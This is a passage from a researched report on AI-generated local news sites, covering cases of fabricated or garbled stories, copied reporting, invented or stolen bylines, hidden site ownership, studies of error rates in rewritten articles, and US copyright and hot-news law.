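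Changing one detail can do as much damage. In October 2023 BNN Breaking, a news site based in Hong Kong, reported that Dean Preston, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had resigned, when he had only left Twitter.

Hoodline, a local news site, falsely reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, faced a murder charge. A county resident came across the story in Google News and wrote about it in Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA*. The district attorney's office was in fact prosecuting someone else, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 825* attributes the error to a misread press release. The office had shared the release on X, where an account's name appears directly above its posts, which may be why Hoodline gave the suspect the prosecutor's title. Hoodline later added a note attributing the error to a "typo",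 according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Missed corrections are the hardest errors to document, because somebody has to save the original before and after the correction and compare both versions with the copy. They are probably common, since a program can copy an article without ever checking it again for changes. In the related case of the Netanyahu hoax, AFP's *Proliferating 'news' sites spew AI-generated fake stories* reports that Global Village Space relabelled its article as "satire" after fact-checkers challenged it. By then, a handful of other sites had published obituaries of the fictional psychiatrist, and an Iranian television host had told viewers to read the article.

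### A shooting that never happened

In December 2023 NewsBreak, then the most downloaded news app in the United States, published a story headlined "Christmas Day Tragedy Strikes Bridgeton, New Jersey". According to New Jersey 101.5, the story described a resident shot dead at a house on West Broad Street and an investigation by the county prosecutor's office, and cited an outlet called New Jersey Insight as its source. Bridgeton's police said nothing similar had happened there around Christmas or in recent memory.

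Reuters' *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction* reports that NewsBreak published a story on Christmas Eve that described a shooting on Christmas Day. The shooting never happened, and an editor would probably have noticed the date. The Star's *US cops say ignore AI-generated story of shooting that never happened* (2023) reports that the article had no byline but carried a notice that AI tools had helped to write it and that it might contain errors.

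NewsBreak licenses articles from large outlets and also uses AI to rewrite press releases and local news from the web. It told Reuters that the false information in its story about a shooting had come from the website findplace.xyz, and that it had removed the story on 28 December, four days after publication. The website's operators did not answer Reuters, so it is unclear whether software invented the shooting or garbled a real one from somewhere else.

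Two charities told Reuters about more practical harm. Food to Power, a food bank in Colorado, said it had to turn people away on three occasions between January and March 2024 because NewsBreak gave the wrong times for food distributions. It complained by email on 30 January and said it received no reply. Harvest912, in Pennsylvania, objected to two articles that wrongly said it was holding a 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people. NewsBreak said it removed all five articles after learning of the errors, which it attributed to incorrect information on the charities' web pages.

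Reuters counted at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI affected local communities. That total includes copied articles and ten stories under fictitious bylines, so it is not a count of factual errors.

### BNN Breaking

BNN Breaking opened in 2022. Its founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, had made millions in online advertising. *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (The New York Times, 2024) includes former employees' descriptions of how it worked. The company hired dozens of people, mainly freelancers with little experience, in countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria, for about $1,000 a month. These workers put other outlets' articles into a language-model tool, which paraphrased them, and then checked the results for errors.

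The tool soon produced hundreds or thousands of stories a day, far more than the staff could check. Chahal told one journalist to concentrate on stories with many readers, such as those on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. Unchecked stories at first carried a generic byline. Later the tool assigned them employees' names at random, and those employees received complaints about articles they had never seen.

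In October 2023, BNN rewrote a report about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct. The original article did not name the defendant because a court order barred the media from doing so. BNN's version appeared with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a well-known Irish DJ who had no connection with the case. According to The New York Times, the software had presumably looked for a picture of a "prominent Irish broadcaster". The rewritten text could have been entirely accurate, so checking the text alone might not have revealed the error.

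MSN promoted the story, and for hours it was on the default home page of Microsoft's Edge browser in Ireland. Microsoft licensed BNN's articles and shared the advertising revenue, as it did with Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Google News often showed BNN's stories, and The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian linked to them. These companies all made the site look more trustworthy, although none had checked the articles as an editor would. BNN claimed ten million visitors a month.

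The Fanning story disappeared a day later. In January 2024 Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation in Ireland's High Court, and BNN responded with an article accusing him of "desperate tactics". In February BNN reported that a New Hampshire restaurant was closing, apparently after confusing it with a Boston restaurant of the same name that was for sale.

BNN's stories disappeared from Google's search results soon after the March 2024 update, and Microsoft ended its licence with BNN. BNN stopped publishing in early April and deleted its articles. Within about a week, the same operation was running a new site called TrimFeed. That site shut down in June after a reporter told Chahal that the newspaper's investigation was about to appear.

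### A hand check of American newspapers

The closest thing to an error rate comes from newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram's commercial detector labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%.

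The detector flagged 1.7% of articles from papers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% from smaller ones. It flagged 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. One title in the sample, the Argonaut, was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters, so the study included at least one outlet that resembles an AI-run news site.

The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, to see how many disclosed the use of AI. Only seven did. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and the researchers found no policy for the other 186.

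They then reviewed another set of 200 articles by hand for hallucinations.

| Detector's label | Articles reviewed | Articles with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 100 | 41 |
| Human-written | 100 | 5 |

The first rate is 8.2 times the second. One AI-labelled article said that a federal programme would expire in 2030 rather than 2027. Another, a newspaper's account of its own history, said the paper was printed five days a week when it was printed twice a week. A third, on a Board of Commissioners meeting, worded most of its quotations differently from the transcript.

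The gap is too wide to be chance, but the size of the ratio is uncertain because only five articles in the human group were faulty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 20. The 41% is the share of articles with at least one error, not the share of claims that were wrong. If each article had 20 checkable claims and errors fell at random, 41% would mean that about 2.6% of the claims were wrong.

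Russell and colleagues do not explain how they chose the claims, how many they checked in each article or whether the reviewers knew the detector's label. Reviewers who knew it may have looked harder for mistakes in the AI-labelled articles. Russell and colleagues also don't say whether they matched the two groups of articles by newspaper or subject. Small papers use more AI and have fewer editors, so some of the extra errors might have occurred without AI.

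One of their examples is doubtful too. An article stated that 52% of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the true figure was 19%. The sentence begins "We know that", which suggests the article may have accurately quoted somebody who got the number wrong.

Two of the researchers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the technical report on Pangram's detector, and the paper lists Pangram Labs as an affiliation. The company's commercial interest makes the missing details of the hand check more important. The labels have some outside support, since a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of 1,000 articles.

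The 41% figure may be too high or too low for AI-run news sites. These sites have no editors to catch mistakes, which should make them less accurate. But their models usually work from a finished article, while a newspaper reporter may give a model only rough notes, leaving it more gaps to fill. The 404 Media founder who commissioned Prototype.Press, for example, found no factual errors in its rewrites.

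### What one rewrite changes

Even a rewrite without an obvious mistake can make a claim sound more certain than it was. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) told language models to rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if reporting them in The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed greater certainty. It saw each pair in both orders to reduce the influence of position.

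| Model | Rewrites with changed certainty | Rewrites that sounded more certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% |

Journalists writing news stories about the same findings also changed the certainty, in 23.9% of cases. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have known more than the one sentence.

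Many of these changes are slight. In a test with 129 people, GPT-5.4 mini matched the average opinion better than a typical participant did, but the participants often disagreed with one another. The changes were also less common in longer texts. When models worked on whole academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and at least three quarters of those changes made the claim sound stronger. The researchers had not tested that version of the method against human judgment.

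Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty cut the average rate for news rewriting from 64.3% to 41.9%. Newer models are now available, but a site that spends half a cent on an article is likely to use one of the cheaper models.

An owner could also have a second model check each rewrite. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this by planting one change in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" in place of "roughly 1.5 percent". Four models had to decide whether the new passage still meant the same as the original, once with the rest of the passage unaltered and once with every other sentence reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the rest was unaltered and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. The other three models also missed more changes in the reworded passages.

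A short checklist of things to compare, including frequency, certainty and scope, reduced DeepSeek's wrong approvals to one in 78. But Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist would make a model reject accurate rewrites. A checker that rejected most of them would be useless to a site publishing 50 articles a day.

### Rewrites of rewrites

If one site rewrites an article that another site has already rewritten, the second model works only from the first model's version. It cannot restore a missing detail and may replace it with a plausible guess. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) simulated such chains, mostly by having small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the latest version into separate claims and checked them against the original.

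One text was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it was about a bus that was fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation, and an explosion had been added.

When the model Llama repeatedly translated news articles into another language and back, accuracy fell more than four times as fast with Thai as with French. In a chain with four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds. In another test, the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English, which is closer to what AI-run news sites do. Accuracy fell more steadily in that test and was still falling after 100 rounds.

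Strict instructions reduced the damage in the translation chains, and so did a low "temperature", the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. But Belem and colleagues found that at zero temperature, their models changed the certainty of claims more often, mostly by making the claims stronger.

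Mohamed and colleagues used models with seven to nine billion parameters, far weaker than the best current ones. Two tests with 2026 models suggest that errors still build up, but more slowly than the first round would imply. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them sound more certain after one round and 40% after five. An independent 20% risk in each round would have produced 67%. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

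In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the originals after one pair and 71.5% after ten pairs, or 20 edits. If every pair had caused the same proportional loss, the final score would have been about 56%. The older GPT-4o ended at 14.7%, so newer models are much better at this. The tasks were complicated edits to ledgers, recipes and computer code, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate a rewritten news story would be.

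Most of the documented sites copy directly from the outlets that did the reporting, so their articles go through one rewrite. Longer chains occur, as when NewsBreak took its shooting story from findplace.xyz, but nobody has measured how common they are. An owner can avoid the build-up of errors by always rewriting from the original report.

### An audit that would give an average

The known errors and known sites can't be used to calculate an error rate, because neither is a representative sample. Fanning's case became public because he is famous and had lawyers, while a wrong date in a story about a swimming pool may never be read by anyone who knows the right one. NewsGuard found the sites on its first list through leftover chatbot messages, so the list is biased towards careless owners. Manach's list depends less on visible mistakes, but owners with hundreds of sites would dominate any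 average taken from it.

A sound audit would have to choose both the sites and the claims at random:

1. Take every site that appeared in Google News or Discover during one month, draw a random sample, and keep those that meet NewsGuard's four tests.
2. Choose articles at random from each site and save them.
3. Find the report that each article copied, in the version that was online at the time.
4. List the claims in the article, including the headline, quotations and pictures, and choose some at random.
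5. Have two people who don't know which site published the article compare each claim with the original, and then with independent evidence such as a court record.
6. Return after a month to see whether corrections to the original have reached the copy.

The fifth step would classify the errors. A false claim that matches the original was copied, one that differs from it was introduced in the rewriting, and one with no counterpart was probably invented. The auditors should check human-written articles on the same subjects in the same way, so that they can compare the error rates.

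Suppose the auditors take five articles from each of 200 sites. Articles from one site come from the same software and tend to share its faults, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 unrelated articles. With m articles per site and a correlation of ρ between them, the equivalent number of unrelated articles is:

**effective sample = total articles / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 articles give about as precise an estimate as 556 independent articles would. An estimated error rate of 40% would then have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. If two people each spent ten minutes on every claim, checking five claims per article would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Checking the comparison articles would add to that.

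The result would describe the average article, but most articles on these sites probably have very few readers. To estimate how many errors people see, researchers would have to weight each article by its views, and only the site owners and companies such as Google have those figures.

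## Copied reporting, invented authors and hidden owners

To check a rewritten article, readers first have to find out where it came from, which may include who did the reporting, who wrote the text and who owns the site. A local paper normally names the reporter above the story and the owner somewhere on its website. On an AI-run news site, the rewriting usually removes any mention of the outlet that did the reporting, the byline may name someone who doesn't exist, and the contact page may give an email address with no name attached.

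### Who did the reporting

In August 2023 NewsGuard identified 37 sites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets such as CNN, The New York Times and Reuters without credit. Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) report in *Plagiarism-Bot?* that all 37 had published leftover chatbot messages, some of which identified the source. Roadan.com published a chatbot's refusal to rewrite copyrighted material from the Financial Times, but the rest of the page was a reworded Financial Times report with the same interviewees. A message on Walli.us described the text as a paraphrase made "to avoid plagiarism".

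The analysts also looked for matching phrases. Global Village Space's story about an American football player opened with "passion for music" and "escape from the football field", which appear in separate places in the New York Times original. Either phrase alone could be a coincidence, but finding both in an article that also contains a stray chatbot message about rewriting leaves little doubt that a chatbot reworded the Times story.

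Only two of the sites replied to NewsGuard's questions. TopStories.com.ng wrote, "You are all mad." Liverpool Digest said its articles were "unique and human made", although it had published chatbot messages.

Ordinary plagiarism software was little help. The analysts put 43 of the rewritten articles through Grammarly's checker, which failed to find the source of 34 and rated ten of those as containing no plagiarism. Grammarly said its tool detects text copied word for word. If a local paper wrote, "The council will close the pool in June after repairs proved too expensive," a model might turn this into "Rising repair bills mean the pool will shut in June, the council has decided." The two sentences give the same news but have no three consecutive words in common.

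Investigators therefore compare the facts as well as the wording. In 2023 Semafor found that the financial site Investing.com had published a four-paragraph article on a cryptocurrency a few hours after a blog called CryptoNewsLand ran one of the same length. The two articles shared nine statistics and cited the same dataset. Investing.com disclosed that it had used AI with an editor's oversight, but it did not credit the blog.

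The best evidence of copying is a detail that could have come from only one place, such as a mistake or a quotation that only one reporter obtained. Matching facts are weaker evidence, because two writers may have used the same press release. Timing can help a little. Indicator studied more than 100 episodes from DNN, an AI podcast network, and found that many reused the facts, structure and even phrases of news articles published only minutes earlier. But two newsrooms that receive the same announcement can also publish within minutes of each other.

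### Nota News and National Today

Nota, an American company that sells AI tools to newsrooms, launched 11 local news sites in September 2025. They covered counties from California to Georgia in English and Spanish, and two part-time editors ran them all. The articles were supposed to come from public records, press releases and recordings of meetings.

In March 2026, Tom Lappas, publisher of the Henrico Citizen in Virginia, found his paper's stories and photographs on Nota's Henrico site. After he complained, Axios' *AI-powered news sites launch in Henrico and Chesterfield* (2026) reported his allegations. County officials told Axios they had not known the sites existed.

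Poynter (2026) then compared Nota's articles with those of other outlets and found more than 70 articles that used local journalists' work without credit. The work came from at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets, some of which belonged to Nota's own customers. More than 30 pictures were also copied.

Several of the articles contained details that could not have come from a shared press release. The Kansas City Star had written, "The Star is not naming the students" involved in a fight. Nota's version kept the sentence, though it did not mention the Star anywhere else. Another article, published two years after the vote, reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care. It included quotations that a Salt Lake City television reporter had obtained for the original story in 2024.

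The network closed within days of the first questions, which Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* dates to Friday 27 March. All 11 sites were offline by the following Tuesday. The Boston Globe also stopped using Nota's tools, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota*.

Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, blamed contractors who had not followed the company's standards. He described the sites as "live experiments" that the public was never meant to see, and said each story got perhaps three to nine views. But Nota had issued a press release listing the web addresses of all 11 sites, and one of them asked readers to contribute $5 a month. Brandau said the contributions page was also a test and had brought in no money.

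Jorge Rodriguez, the editor Nota dismissed, gave a different account. In *Jorge Rodriguez public statement* (Rodriguez, 2026), he apologised to the journalists and accepted responsibility, but said the project had no clear editorial guidelines and no editors checking the work. He told Poynter that the goal was 10 to 15 stories a day, that he could not reach it by ordinary reporting, and that nobody had told him to avoid local news articles. He searched for news about a county, ran what he found through Nota's software, looked over the result and published it.

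Brandau and Rodriguez disagree about whether a rule existed, but on either account nobody enforced one. The copying went on for about six months, and Nota acted only after a reporter called.

National Today, another site that Futurism investigated in 2026, is a project of TOP Agency, a public relations firm, according to a press release from AMPLIFY (2026). AMPLIFY reports that Futurism found the site had systematically republished other outlets' journalism in new wording, sometimes with the direct quotations left in. AMPLIFY is also a public relations agency and may gain from a competitor's embarrassment, so its summary deserves some caution. A publicity firm could use a busy news site to publish stories about its clients, but the copied articles alone don't prove that TOP Agency did so.

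### Who wrote the text

Readers use bylines to see who is responsible for a mistake, but a program can put any name in a byline. Miami New Times reported that in June 2024 the local news site Hoodline published more than 100 Miami stories in six days under four AI bylines. Each supposed writer averaged more than four stories a day. Sports Illustrated's website had earlier published articles under the names of authors who did not exist. When one of these names disappeared from the site, the old articles appeared under a new invented name, and Poynter noted that the site ran no editor's note explaining the change.

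Articles can also quote invented people. EFF, the American digital rights group, lists five nonexistent staff members whom a site called News-USA Today quoted as EFF experts within two months. One call to the organisation is enough to expose this kind of invention.

Readers have more trouble spotting a stolen name than an invented one, because a search for it turns up a real journalist's career. A search for an invented reporter finds no earlier work, which may make the reader suspicious. The Ashland Daily Tidings, a newspaper in southern Oregon, closed in 2023, and a website soon appeared under its name with a staff of apparent reporters. Oregon Public Broadcasting found in 2024 that some of the names belonged to journalists elsewhere who had no connection to the site, and that others appeared to be invented.

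A similar case came to light in November 2026. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) describes how Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, monitored centraljersey.com, the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times and the South Philly Review for several months. All four had connections to established local papers. Centraljersey.com had been the web address of several such papers, including The Princeton Packet, founded in 1786.

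At least three journalists had author pages on centraljersey.com with articles they had not written and photographs of other people. Steven Bassin, who had left almost four years earlier, found his name on a new story about the footballer Lionel Messi. Ken Downey Jr. had left nearly seven years earlier. His biography looked fairly accurate, and the photograph showed a different man of about his age with similar glasses.

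The third, Andrew Martins, had not written for the papers since 2018, but the site dated his latest article 30 July 2026. Martins was looking for work at the time, and an editor who searched for his name could have mistaken the article for his writing. Most of his real articles had disappeared from the site, including those that won him four state press awards, so the towns he had covered lost part of their public record.

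Binswanger and Comber-Wilen identified false bylines by asking the people named on the articles whether they had written them. A denial is strong evidence that a byline is false, but it doesn't show who or what produced the text. An AI-text detector could help determine whether AI wrote it, but could not identify the person who ran the software.

An investigator can test the photograph with a reverse image search, uploading it to a search engine that looks for other copies online. If the same face appears under another name or in a catalogue of stock photographs, the author page is false. Finding no copies does not show whether the author is real, because a newly generated AI portrait has no earlier copies and a search for many real reporters on small papers would also find none.

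False bylines also occur at companies with a known owner, such as Clickout Media and Brown Brothers Media, where journalists at least know whom to complain to. A journalist alleged that Cleveland.com, the site of Ohio's main newspaper, published an AI-written article under her name without her consent while she was on her honeymoon (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*).

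### Who owns the site

The South Florida Standard published three stories a day in early 2026, weekends included. Its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, was supposedly a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. Payne, a reporter for The Florida Trib, found that Delgado and the site's other journalists were AI creations with generated portraits. Almost none had any history outside the site, apart from a few social media accounts with no posts or followers. Many of the articles seemed to come from Florida Politics, a site with real reporters.

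The Trib asked Casey Frechette, a journalism professor with long experience in web development, to examine the site's code. He found that the Standard was built from the same source code as South Carolina's Charleston Sentinel and the San Francisco Download, and said he was "99% confident" that one operator managed them. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps clients push unwanted results down in web searches.

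The site's administrators answered the first questions by email without giving their names. They said that software had generated the reporters' names at random, that any resemblance to real people was a coincidence, and that they planned to sell the site once it ranked well in searches. Drew Chapin, the founder of The Discoverability Company, later acknowledged that the site was his. He called it a six-month experiment, meant partly to show why his clients' unwanted search results were so persistent.

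Evidence contradicts parts of this explanation. Archived pages show that at least one of the sites dated back to 2023. Across the three sites, the Trib found at least nine "reporters" who shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage had the name of someone convicted of fraud. One of those convicted was Chapin, who had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021. Another "reporter", who covered cars, shared a name with a person convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist. A few matches could be chance, since some names are common, but chance is unlikely to explain a match for every reporter on a homepage.

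The profiles were probably meant to give people with criminal records more respectable search results. Chapin had advised a support group for white-collar offenders to "displace the old stuff" with new material, and some of the supposed reporters had personal websites with links to his company. He would neither confirm nor deny that any of them were clients, so it is unknown whether they paid for the profiles or even knew about them.

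Chapin also declined to give a full list of his sites. He said there were 17, with more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors per page. If each visitor viewed one page, the network would have earned $220 from adverts at the assumed rate of $5 per thousand views, so advertising is very unlikely to have been the aim. Chapin concluded that the experiment had not worked very well, because search engines could tell his sites from real news outlets. The Standard went offline after the Trib began asking questions.

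Chapin's admission matters because shared code alone doesn't prove that sites have the same owner. A freelancer who builds hundreds of sites for different clients may use much the same code for all of them. A link to a company in the code might mean only that the company built the site for a client.

Domain records, which show when and through which company someone registered a web address, have similar limits. They can show that a supposedly long-established paper has an address only three months old. But many owners pay a privacy service to keep their names out of the records, and those who don't can give false details. Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* found that Slay News, a prolific source of false health and climate stories, claimed to be American but was registered in Britain. It also connected the site to a British web designer whose company had run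 a similar site. Reporters can use such a connection to decide whom to question, but it doesn't prove that the designer owns Slay News.

Tyler Johnston's investigation of The Wire by Acutus uncovered the form that a person would fill in to generate an article, and tied the site most closely to a publicity agency, Novus Public Affairs. According to Plagiarism Today, the agency's clients include Targeted Victory, a right-wing consulting firm with connections to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backed by the AI industry. The form is good evidence of how the site produced its articles. The connections suggest a possible motive for the fundraising group, but they do not show that it ordered or paid for any story.

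| Test | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | That one article used another, if they share an exclusive quotation or a mistake | Whether a person or a model did the rewriting |
| Contacting the named author | That the byline is false | Who produced the article |
| Reverse image search | That an author's photograph shows someone else | Whether the author exists, if the search finds no copies |
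| Domain records | When someone registered the address, and sometimes who | The real owner, if the details are hidden or false |
| Shared advertising account | That the same person or company collects the money from several sites | The name behind the account, and who chooses the articles |
| Shared code | That the sites probably have the same builder | Whether they have the same owner |

A shared advertising account is usually better evidence that two sites have the same owner than shared code is, because few owners would let a stranger collect their advertising income. Sites without adverts can't be linked this way.

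### Automation where there are no reporters

Nota said it wanted to serve places with little local news. A 2025 study by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, which Poynter cites, found that over 50 million Americans have little or no reliable local news. Chesterfield, one of Nota's Virginia counties, lost its newspaper in 2023. The county has four full-time reporters for every 100,000 people, according to Axios' *Richmond has more local reporters than most U.S. cities* (2025).

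In such a place, a council meeting may go unreported unless the report is automated. The council already publishes an agenda and often a recording. A model can summarise them in minutes, and an editor can check the summary and label it as AI-generated. This doesn't copy anyone's journalism, and residents can learn about plans such as a pool closure while they can still object.

South Shore News uses AI to cover government meetings in 19 communities south of Boston and had 350 paying subscribers by June 2026, according to Kennedy in *Midcoast Villager*. Kennedy finds the whole idea appalling. The site's founder also holds elected office in one town, Whitman, which is awkward for a publisher of local government news. By November, Kennedy had noticed a sudden increase in AI-generated local news around Boston (*How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime*, 2026).

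South Shore News and a similar site, All About Town, both carry warnings, but these don't make their summaries reliable. What Works' *The triumph of hope over experience* (2025) quotes one warning that disclaims any responsibility for accuracy. It argues that such sites are a poor place to find out what happened at a meeting, even when people supervise them. Readers in a town without reporters also have few ways to check the summaries.

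Nota's failure is strong evidence against setting a high quota and leaving contractors to meet it. It is much weaker evidence against labelled and supervised automation, because Nota's sites had neither labels nor supervision. Their pages named the software that powered them but did not explain how the sites used AI. Russell and colleagues found that undisclosed AI writing is also common in newspapers.

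Another of Nota's journalists, Dulce Ramos, used the same tools without copying local outlets. She worked from official websites and recordings of meetings, and produced 10 to 15 stories a week, while Rodriguez described a goal of 10 to 15 a day. Her experience suggests the copying was avoidable at a slower pace. Nobody has published a check of her articles' accuracy, and official sources did not prevent errors elsewhere on the network, where a story based on a press release called the painter Georgia O'Keeffe "Ga. O'Keeffe".

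Nota also chose some unsuitable counties for its test. Axios reporters found that several were not on Medill's list of news deserts, and Johnson County in Kansas already had its own outlets. Where a local paper exists, a hurried editor can copy its reporting and harm the paper. There would be far less reporting to copy in a county with no reporters.

Cost may be the hardest problem. Brandau told The Wall Street Journal that a Nota story cost less than $10 to produce. Rodriguez was earning $30 an hour by the end, so $10 would have paid for 20 minutes of his time, and watching a three-hour council meeting would have cost $90. Lappas, the Henrico publisher, made the same objection, though he put the cost of a properly reported article at hundreds or thousands of dollars. Even a carefully checked summary would cost far less than that.

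Software could make checking faster by linking each claim to the moment in the recording that supports it. An editor who spent two minutes on each of ten claims would finish in 20 minutes, at a cost within Nota's $10. This check would catch false statements but miss omissions, such as leaving the pool closure out of a summary.

Omissions are a concern because software can leave out stories that editors consider important. Local News Matters, a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared the stories its editors picked for daily roundups with those an AI system picked and found relatively little overlap. The comparison is loose because the editors chose about 15 stories a day and the system chose six or seven. The site also wondered whose choices readers would prefer.

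Official records also cover only what officials do. In January 2026 Dina Weinstein, a reporter for the Henrico Citizen, saw hundreds of people on social media excited about a Mexican bakery's holiday cakes. She went there, interviewed the staff in Spanish, tasted the cake and took photographs. A program working from agendas and press releases would not have found that story, and Nota's site had it only because it copied hers.

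## What the law says about copying and labelling

The Henrico Citizen can claim copyright in Dina Weinstein's article about the bakery, but not in the news that residents were excited about its cakes. Copyright protects a reporter's wording and, to some extent, the selection and arrangement of material. It does not protect facts, however much work went into finding them, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in Feist v. Rural (1991), a case about a telephone directory. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also excludes "news of the day". Machine rewriting is legally awkward because it copies an article's facts but changes the protected wording.

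### One paragraph, three versions

Suppose a local paper publishes this invented paragraph:

> The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close Millbrook's swimming pool in June, after engineers said a new roof would cost £2.3 million. For sixty years people have gone to the pool to meet as well as to swim. The town has already lost its cinema and bus station.

| Version | Text on the other site | Likely legal position |
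|---|---|---|
| Copied | The same three sentences under a new headline | Infringes copyright |
| Closely paraphrased | "Councillors decided on Tuesday, by seven votes to four, to shut Millbrook pool in June because engineers say a new roof would cost £2.3 million. For six decades it has served as the town's lounge, complete with diving board. It will now follow the bus station and the cinema." | Open to dispute |
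| Newly written | "Millbrook's swimming pool will close in June. A new roof would have cost £2.3 million, according to engineers, and councillors approved the closure by seven votes to four." | Probably lawful |

The close paraphrase changes nearly every phrase but keeps the joke about the living room, the comparison with the cinema and the order of the sentences. If the resemblance continued for 600 words, the paper would have a reasonable case. The newly written version takes only the facts. A language model can produce either version, depending on its instructions.

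Even a rewritten article may involve an infringing copy, because the program has to copy the whole original article before sending it to the model. An American site owner could plead fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. That defence looks weak when the purpose is to publish a competing article, but the newspaper would have to find out about the copying before it could sue.

American courts have not yet settled how closely a machine paraphrase can follow an article without infringing copyright. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a group of publishers' claim that the AI company Cohere infringed their copyright with summaries that did not repeat their articles word for word. The ruling let the claim go ahead but did not decide it.

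### Claims in American courts

A US publisher must register an article with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. If it registered in time, it can claim $750 to $30,000 per article without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 for wilful copying. Registering every story separately is impractical for a small paper, so in 2024 the office began letting news websites register a month of updates together.

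Publishers can also sue over the removal of copyright information, such as the author's name or the copyright notice. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. This type of claim seems to fit a program that strips the byline from every article it takes, but the publisher must show that the person responsible had reason to know the removal would assist or hide infringement. If the rewrite takes only facts, there may be no infringement to assist or hide. Some courts also require the copy to be identical or nearly identical to the original.

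The much older claim of "hot news" misappropriation fits these sites better. During the First World War, Britain and France barred the International News Service (INS), an American news agency, from their telegraph cables. INS took Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and wired them to its own customers, rewriting some. In International News Service v. Associated Press (1918), the Supreme Court ruled that a competitor could not do this while the news was still fresh, although any reader could repeat the facts. Justice Brandeis dissented, partly because he thought legislators were better placed than judges to write such a rule.

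Little of that protection remains. In 1938 the Supreme Court ended the general federal judge-made law on which the INS decision rested, so the claim now exists only in some states, chiefly New York. Federal copyright law also overrides state claims that do much the same job. In NBA v. Motorola (1997), a federal appeals court said a hot-news claim could survive only if:

- the publisher spends money to gather the information;
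- the information loses its value quickly;
- the other company takes a free ride on that work;
- the two compete directly;
- such copying would reduce the incentive to gather the news so far that it threatens the product's existence or quality.

In 2011 the same court rejected a claim by several banks against Theflyonthewall.com, which reported their share recommendations. It noted that the site did its own work to collect the recommendations and named the banks as their source. A site that copies a local paper within half an hour and hides the source looks much more like INS. But the paper would still have to prove the last condition, and its traffic has usually fallen for several reasons. Newspapers' misappropriation claims against AI companies have also failed so far. In April 2025 a federal judge dismissed such claims by The New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, holding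 that copyright law overrode them.

All Headline News, the closest American precedent for an AI-run news site, had no reporters and employed people to copy or reword stories they found online. AP sued in 2008, and the following year a judge allowed its claims over hot news and the removal of copyright information to proceed. The company then settled for an undisclosed sum and agreed to stop using AP's stories to compete with it. NewsBreak, the app that published the report of a shooting that never happened, paid the local news publisher Patch Media $1.75 million in 2022 to settle a copyright suit, according to Reuters. Both cases settled before any final ruling, and both involved companies that the publishers could find.

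### The European right and the News.dayFR case

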